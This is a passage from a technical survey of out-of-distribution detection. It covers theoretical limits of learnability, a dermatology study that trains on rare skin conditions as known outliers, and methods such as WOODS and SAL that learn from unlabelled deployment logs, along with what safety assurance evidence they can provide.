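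Ruling out overlap does not guarantee learnability either. In ordinary supervised learning, a family of rules is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, and it is normally finite for neural networks of a fixed size. The 2024 paper proves that such a family still cannot learn to detect every possible non-overlapping outlier distribution if its rules can accept infinitely many inputs. For fully connected networks, detection in this setting is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that this gives little practical assurance.

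Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough for learning in problems where some rule in the family makes no errors. In January 2025, Garov and Chaudhuri disproved this with a family of VC dimension 1, in which each rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. No finite sample of inliers is enough to identify the number that the correct rule rejects. They also proved that for every learner there are non-overlapping inlier and outlier distributions on which its expected error is at least about α(1 − α), where α is the fraction of inputs that are outliers. If α is 10%, this bound is about 9%, while accepting every input gives an error of 10%.

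Their positive results need stronger assumptions. Even with a known gap between inliers and outliers, nobody can say in advance how many examples a learner needs unless the inliers also lie within a region of known size. Assuming the inliers fill a convex region is not enough in two or more dimensions. If nearly all the inliers lie on a circle and the rest inside it, the smallest convex shape around any finite sample touches the circle only at the sampled points, so it misses nearly all future inliers.

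These are worst-case results, so some methods may still work well on the outliers people meet in practice. The 2024 paper shows that detection is learnable for images whose classes and styles clearly differ from the inliers'. It concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

The theorems apply to learners that see no outliers. Having a labelled sample of outliers avoids the theorems' limits only if that sample is related in some way to the later outliers.

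## Outliers gathered in use: rare skin diseases and unlabelled deployment data

Known outliers are more likely to resemble later ones if a developer collects them where the detector will be used. A dermatology service already does this, because its records contain hundreds of rare conditions with too few cases each to train a classifier. Any deployed classifier can also log its inputs, and the log will usually contain some unlabelled outliers.

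### Rare skin conditions as known outliers

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used 14,427 cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants took up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras, and each diagnosis combines the views of several dermatologists. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases are the inliers. The other 199 conditions, some with a single case, are the outliers and make up 22% of the cases.

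| | Training | Tuning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions (inliers) | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Cases | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare conditions (outliers) | 68 | 66 | 65 |
| Cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |

No rare condition or patient appears in more than one column. Roy and colleagues also matched the three groups for skin type and for how dangerous the conditions are if untreated.

All the cases, including the inliers, come from the same sites, so this split is weaker in one respect than a three-dataset test. That matters less than usual because the shared sites give a detector little chance of separating inliers from outliers by camera or lighting, but the results do not show how the detector would do at a new clinic. The split is also harsher than real use in one respect, as Roy and colleagues note, because some of the rare conditions seen at a clinic will already be in the detector's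 training data.

### One class for each rare condition

The network outputs probabilities for 94 classes, which are the 26 common conditions and the 68 rare ones in the training set. The loss has two terms:

loss = −log P(y|x) + λ · (−log P(group|x))

P(y|x) is the probability of the correct condition. P(group|x) is the total probability of the correct group, which is all 26 common conditions for an inlier and all 68 rare conditions for an outlier. The detection score is the total probability of the 68 rare conditions.

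Suppose the network gives a rare training case a probability of 0.2 for its true condition, 0.5 for the other rare conditions together and 0.3 for the common ones. The first term is 1.61 and the second, before weighting, is 0.36. If the network moves 0.2 from the common conditions to the other rare ones, the first term stays the same and the second falls to 0.11. The second term therefore rewards the network for putting probability on rare conditions, even the wrong ones. This should help detect conditions missing from the training set, because a case of a new condition might get a probability of only 0.01 for each of the 68 rare classes and still have a total of 0.68.

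Fort and colleagues used a similar design, with one output for each outlier class, but they drew their test outliers from those same classes.

The table gives results for a network pretrained on JFT, a large photograph collection. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over five training runs.

| Method | Trains on outliers | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | No | 72.1 | 69.1 |
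| Mahalanobis distance | No | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Confidence loss | Yes | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One extra class for all outliers | Yes | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 extra classes, λ = 0 | Yes | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| 68 extra classes, λ = 0.1 | Yes | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| 68 extra classes, λ = 1 | Yes | 71.3 | 50.5 |

The confidence loss added less than a point to the baseline. Most of the improvement came from giving each rare condition its own class, which also raised accuracy on the common conditions. The group term added about one more point of AUROC, but with λ = 1 it hurt performance badly. Roy and colleagues report choosing λ = 0.1 after comparing results on the test set, which may slightly overstate the method's performance.

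The first two rows are not strictly unsupervised either, because for every method the developers kept the version of the network with the best AUROC on the 1,082 tuning outliers.

The benefit grew with the number of rare conditions in training. With 17 conditions (230 cases) AUROC was 73.1%, only a point above the softmax baseline. With 34 conditions (483 cases) it was 77.4%, and with 51 (768 cases) it was 78.7%. Because conditions and cases increased together, it is unclear whether the gain came from more conditions or more cases. Roy and colleagues see no plateau at 68 conditions, but going from 51 to 68 added 0.7 points, less than the spread between training runs.

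Averaging five networks with different pretraining raised AUROC to 83.0% and accuracy to 76.3%. For high-risk conditions, AUROC was 89.2%, compared with 81.6% for an ensemble with a single extra class. Roy and colleagues report results by risk level and skin type, but not for each condition. Results for each condition would be useful because, as Ye and colleagues' experiments with labelled shirts show, the average can improve while some kinds of outlier become harder to detect.

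According to Roy and colleagues, most earlier detection work on skin images was easier. It used pictures from a dermatoscope, a magnifying device rarely found outside dermatology clinics, and covered a handful of pigmented lesions. Most of the outliers were very different from the training images, such as pictures with no skin. Many of these methods, like ODIN, compute a new score from the outputs or features of a trained classifier, whereas training with the 68 extra classes changes the features themselves. The main dermatology comparison does not include ODIN, which would probably have scored close to the softmax baseline, as it did on near outliers in Liang and colleagues' tests.

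### Counting the cost of mistakes

Roy and colleagues assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake, because AUROC does not measure whether the detector is worth having in a clinic. A dermatologist checked their choices. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the patient's condition is common or rare. Declining to diagnose a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient can still seek advice elsewhere. Correct diagnoses and correct refusals have no penalty.

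These losses imply a rule like the one Narasimhan and colleagues derived for selective prediction. Suppose a case has probability u of being an outlier, and the classifier would get it wrong 24% of the time if it were an inlier. The expected loss is u + 0.24(1 − u) for answering and 0.5(1 − u) for declining. The system should therefore decline when the chance of a rare condition is above about 21%, where the two are equal.

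The ensemble of five varied networks had a lower total cost than the simpler ensemble at every threshold, and its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of outliers. The lowest-cost threshold depends on the mix of cases in the test set, where 44% are outliers. At 76.3% accuracy on the 1,192 common cases, diagnosing everyone would give a total cost of about 1,219, with 282 from the common cases and 937 from the rare ones. Diagnosing no one would give a total cost of only 596.

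In the original records, rare conditions are about a fifth of cases. At that rate, the total penalty per 1,000 patients would be about 390 for diagnosing everyone and 400 for refusing everyone. The best threshold would let the system answer more often than the best threshold on the test set does. The penalty is also the same for missing a life-threatening condition as for missing a harmless one, although dermatologists had already graded the conditions by risk.

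### What a rejection means when outliers are rare

In many uses outliers are much rarer than one in five. If 100 of 10,000 inputs (1%) are outliers, a threshold that accepts 95% of inliers rejects 495 of the 9,900 inliers. The table compares two detectors at that threshold, with detection rates of 99.8% and 9.9%. Both rates come from a single CIFAR-10 classifier trained with the confidence loss and tested, respectively, on the kind of outlier it had seen and on one it had not.

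| Outliers the detector catches | Inliers rejected | Outliers rejected | Share of rejections that are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 495 | about 100 | 17% |
| 9.9% | 495 | about 10 | 2% |

Even with the nearly perfect detector, five out of six rejected inputs are not outliers. The weak detector does little better than rejecting inputs at random, in which case 1% of the rejected inputs would be outliers.

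A stricter threshold helps if the scores separate well. In the one-dimensional example with inliers from N(0,1) and outliers from N(4,1), accepting 99% of inliers instead of 95% cuts the false alarms from 495 to 99. The detector then catches 95 of the 100 outliers instead of 99, and about half of the inputs it rejects are outliers.

For the same reason, collecting labelled outliers from a running system takes a lot of work. A person who reviews every rejection labels about 595 inputs to find nearly all the outliers with the better detector, but 505 to find only ten with the weaker one. The weaker detector already catches outliers like these ten, so adding them to the training set may do little to help it detect the other 90. A random sample avoids this bias, but it takes about 1,000 labels to find ten outliers.

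### Why an unlabelled mix can replace labels

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that the log may not need labelling. Their method learns from a sample of known inliers and an unlabelled mixture of inliers and outliers. STEP uses "semi-supervised" in a similar sense, but Blanchard, Lee and Scott's method needs no class labels.

Suppose a share α of the log consists of outliers. As with Narasimhan and colleagues' wild sample, the ratio of the log's density to the inlier density is then

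p_log(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − α) + α·R(x)

where R is the outlier-to-inlier likelihood ratio. As long as α is above zero, the left-hand side rises whenever R does, so both rank inputs in the same order. A developer can therefore train a classifier to separate known inliers from logged inputs and use its score to detect outliers. There is no need to know α or to find out which logged inputs are the outliers.

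The next table shows the ratio for inliers from N(0,1) and outliers from N(4,1).

| Input x | R | Ratio when 1% of the log are outliers | Ratio when 10% are outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 55 | 1.54 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 30.8 | 299 |

The order is the same in every column, but a small α shrinks the differences, which makes them harder to learn from a finite sample. Blanchard and colleagues prove that errors grow in proportion to 1/α. For example, a detector might accept 0.1 percentage points more of the log than the best detector with the same false alarm rate. It would then miss 1 percentage point more of the outliers if α is 10%, and 10 points more if α is 1%.

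The log can also reveal outliers that look ordinary individually. In the one-dimensional example where outliers cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, no sensible detector trained without outliers would reject inputs at zero. But if 1% of the log comes from that cluster, the log's density at zero is about twice the density from inliers alone. A classifier with enough data can learn to reject that narrow region.

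The method fails if the log contains no outliers, because the two samples then come from the same distribution and a classifier can't separate them better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a few artificial points, spread evenly over the input space, to the log. Without real outliers, these points lead the classifier to reject low-density inputs, as standard unsupervised methods do. Any real outliers in the log soon outweigh the artificial ones.

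The theorems on the limits of detection without outliers do not apply here, because the log contains information about the outliers. With enough data, the detector approaches the best possible one for any outlier distribution, as long as later outliers come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

### WOODS: rejecting as much of the log as possible

Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, adapted this idea to a neural network that also has to classify. Their method, WOODS, solves a constrained problem:

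1. Minimise the share of logged inputs that the detector accepts.
2. Reject at most 5% of known inliers.
3. Keep the classification loss on labelled inliers below a limit, set at twice the loss of the original classifier.

Without the second condition, the detector could reject everything. In a log of 10,000 inputs with 100 outliers, a 5% limit on rejected inliers allows 495 of them to be rejected. A detector that has reached this limit can reject more of the log only by catching more outliers.

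The detector accepts inputs whose energy score is above zero. Gradient descent cannot optimize shares directly because they change in jumps, so training replaces them with smooth approximations. If a condition's limit is exceeded by u, training adds λu + βu²/2 to the loss. After each pass through the data, λ rises with the overshoot, and β also rises if the overshoot is larger than a set tolerance. Training starts from the classifier already in use.

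Katz-Samuels and colleagues built artificial logs by mixing half of the CIFAR training images with outliers, and kept the other half as labelled inliers. In the first experiment, outliers made up 10% of the log and came from the same dataset as the test outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the inliers, the average FPR95 over five outlier datasets was 11.5%, compared with 72.1% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier that used no log.

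Plain outlier exposure, which treats every logged input as an outlier, reached 18.9% on the same logs. Nine tenths of those inputs were ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs, so the network was trained to make uncertain predictions on images it should recognise. Its classification accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 74.8% for WOODS.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues still used some labelled outliers in WOODS, as a validation set for choosing its optimisation settings. They also describe an alternative that needs no labelled outliers and follows the same reasoning as training. It picks the settings that accept the fewest held-out logged inputs while accepting 95% of inliers.

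### Results by share of outliers

A second set of experiments varied the share of outliers in the log, with CIFAR-100 as the inliers and random web images as the logged outliers. The table gives FPR95 on held-out images from the same web collection, followed by the average over five other datasets that never appeared in the log.

| Share of outliers in the log | Outlier exposure: web images, other datasets | WOODS: web images, other datasets |
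|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.3, 75.4 | 62.5, 59.1 |
| 10% | 72.2, 73.6 | 55.5, 54.3 |
| 20% | 65.4, 64.7 | 49.9, 50.8 |
| 50% | 53.7, 53.1 | 45.0, 47.9 |
| 100% | 44.3, 45.0 | 45.6, 46.6 |

WOODS has a large advantage when the log mixes outliers with in-distribution data, but the advantage disappears when the log is all outliers. Its FPR95 on the web images still rises by 17 points as the share of outliers falls from 100% to 5%.

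Web images are also much harder than the single-source outliers in the first experiment. When outliers made up 10% of the training log, WOODS accepted 55.5% of new web images if the log contained similar ones, but only 0.5% of house numbers if the log contained house numbers. A log whose outliers all look alike is an easy case, and outliers in a real log are likely to be more varied.

These experiments vary the share of outliers but not the number of different ones. For each training step, Katz-Samuels and colleagues drew a new batch of 128 logged inputs, taking the outliers from a pool of about 200,000 web images. At a 5% share, each batch held about six outliers, but training as a whole used a great many different ones. The experiments do not cover the case of a developer with 10,000 logged inputs and a 1% share, who has only 100 outliers.

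### SAL: filtering the log first

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, proposed SAL, which first picks out likely outliers from the log and then trains on them. The filter has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled inliers.
2. For each logged input, take the classifier's predicted class as if it were the true label and compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how training on that input would change the weights. Subtract the average gradient of the labelled inliers.
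3. Find the single direction along which these gradients are most spread out. An input's score is the square of its gradient's length in that direction.
4. Set a threshold that about 95% of known inliers fall below, and keep the logged inputs above it as candidate outliers.

A single strong outlier can determine the chosen direction. Suppose ten logged inputs have gradients with two components each. Nine are inliers with components of about ±0.1 and ±0.3, and the tenth is an outlier at (3, 0). The squares add up to about 9.1 along the first component and 0.8 along the second, so the chosen direction is close to the first axis. Inliers score about 0.01 and the outlier about 9.

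The filter depends on the classifier being unsure about outliers. When the predicted class has a probability close to 1, the loss and its gradient are close to zero whatever the image shows, so the filter can miss an outlier that the classifier labels with near certainty.

After filtering, SAL trains a binary classifier on the network's features to separate labelled inliers from the candidates. The next table shows both stages with CIFAR-100 as the inliers and photographs of textures as the outliers in both the log and the test. The fourth column follows from the first three.

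| Share of outliers in the log | Logged outliers the filter misses | Logged inliers it keeps by mistake | Share of candidates that are outliers | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 3.1% | 52% | 5.8 |
| 10% | 30% | 3.7% | 68% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 22% | 4.5% | 81% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.7% | 94% | 5.6 |
| 90% | 26% | 4.8% | 99% | 5.9 |

FPR95 hardly changes, although nearly half of the candidates are inliers when the share is 5%. This may be because, as Blanchard and colleagues argue, inliers in the outlier sample compress the likelihood ratio without changing how it ranks inputs. The choice of filter still matters. When Du and colleagues replaced theirs with an earlier gradient-based score, average FPR95 over five datasets rose from 1.9% to 23.8%.

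Outlier shares below 5% are untested. If the filter's error rates at 1% were the same as at 5%, it would select about 63 outliers and 307 inliers from a log of 10,000 inputs, so 17% of the candidates would be outliers. The true percentage would probably be lower, because the filter misses more outliers as their share falls from 50% to 5%.

When 10% of the log consisted of outliers from the same source as the test outliers, SAL's FPR95 on CIFAR-100 averaged 1.9%, compared with 7.8% for the better of two versions of WOODS. On near outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and CIFAR-100 as both the logged and test outliers, FPR95 was 24.5% for SAL and 38.9% for WOODS. Du and colleagues prove that SAL's error approaches the best possible under certain conditions, including plenty of data and a log that differs enough from the inliers. The proof assumes that later outliers come from the same distribution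 as the logged ones.

### When tomorrow's outliers differ from the logged ones

Learning from a log assumes that the logged outliers, rather than the known ones, resemble later outliers. This assumption is more plausible when the log is recent and the setting is stable, but it can still fail, for example when a new product appears on a production line or a disease arrives in a new region.

Two experiments by Katz-Samuels and colleagues provide a partial test. The table shows FPR95 when CIFAR-100 is the inlier data and outliers make up 10% of the log. The results in the first two columns were obtained without a log.

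| Test outliers | Energy score | Mahalanobis distance | WOODS, same source in the log | WOODS, web images in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.8 | 57.5 | 0.5 | 71.7 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 79.5 | 21.2 | 0.4 | 59.3 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.3 | 91.2 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| Textures | 79.4 | 39.4 | 17.9 | 61.4 |
| Places | 80.6 | 88.8 | 37.9 | 64.2 |
| Average | 72.1 | 59.6 | 11.5 | 54.3 |

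A log with the wrong outliers still improved on the plain energy score for every dataset, but most of the gain disappeared. On three of the five datasets, the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no log, did better. The two WOODS columns also differ in training length (100 and 50 passes through the data), but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

Performance dropped much less with CIFAR-10 as the inliers. When web images replaced the test source in the log, average FPR95 rose from 3.8% to 9.6% for WOODS and from 0.7% to 7.5% for SAL. Both were still far below the 32.9% of the energy score with no log. A varied log therefore seems to protect against outliers from other sources when the classification task is easy.

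SAL can do worse when the outliers in its log were processed differently from those in the test. Du and colleagues trained it on a CIFAR-100 log containing one version of TinyImageNet, either cropped or resized, and tested it on the other. FPR95 was 43% on the resized images and 19% on the cropped ones. In their main experiments, where the outliers in the log matched those in the test, SAL's highest FPR95 was 5.7%.

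The choice of score affects how much performance drops when the log doesn't match the test data. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried a version of WOODS that replaces the energy score with a small separate network. This version did better when the log matched the test data, but they expected it to do worse when the two differed, and in some experiments it did. The energy score already detects some outliers before any training on the log, while a new network starts out no better than guessing and has to learn to detect outliers entirely from the log.

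A detector trained on a log can also make errors if ordinary inputs have changed since the labelled inliers were collected, because the method attributes every difference between the log and the inliers to outliers. If a clinic buys a new camera, all its new photographs may differ from the training images, and the detector can learn to reject them even when they show common conditions.

These experiments all simulate the log. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) applies WOODS to a more realistic task, classifying plant diseases, and describes access to unlabelled data as the most realistic assumption among the methods it compares. It also simulates the log, by mixing held-out plant images with outliers from ImageNet-O, a public collection. A more direct test would be to train a detector on one month's log and measure how well it detects the next month's outliers.

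### Evidence for safety-critical use

Hodge and colleagues discuss safety assurance using the example of a car that reads traffic signs and can slow down when it rejects an input. If it rejects 5% of ordinary signs, it may brake often enough to be dangerous. A safety case therefore needs evidence about both false alarms and missed outliers, and one is harder to measure than the other.

False alarms are easier to measure than missed outliers, because ordinary inputs are plentiful. Reviewing rejected inputs never reveals an outlier that the detector accepted. Suppose a detector catches 90 of the 100 outliers among 10,000 inputs. The other ten are among the 9,415 accepted inputs, so a person who checks 1,000 of these at random will find about one.

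Small test sets provide only weak evidence that a detector will catch rare, dangerous conditions. Roy and colleagues had 64 test cases of high-risk conditions. If a detector caught all 64, its true miss rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% would require testing it on 299 outliers with no misses. If 1% of inputs are outliers, finding 299 would mean labelling about 30,000 inputs. The result would apply only to the kinds of outlier in that sample.

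The log can serve as an alarm without any labels. A detector set to reject 5% of inliers should reject about 500 of 10,000 inputs if none are outliers, give or take 22. With 100 outliers, the detector that catches 99.8% rejects about 595, which is too many to be chance. Blanchard and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the share of outliers:

α ≥ 1 − (share of the log accepted)/(share of inliers accepted)

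Here the limit is 1 − 0.9405/0.95, or about 1%, before allowing for sampling error. The detector that catches 9.9% of outliers rejects about 505 inputs, which looks normal.

A normal rejection rate is weak evidence that a system is meeting no outliers, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to tell from inliers. Blanchard and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method can give a useful upper limit on the share of outliers in continuous data that holds whatever the outliers are. A developer making an assurance argument therefore has to state which kinds of outlier it covers. Roy and colleagues use separate outlier skin conditions for training, tuning and testing, which is one way to support a claim about kinds the developer has not yet seen.
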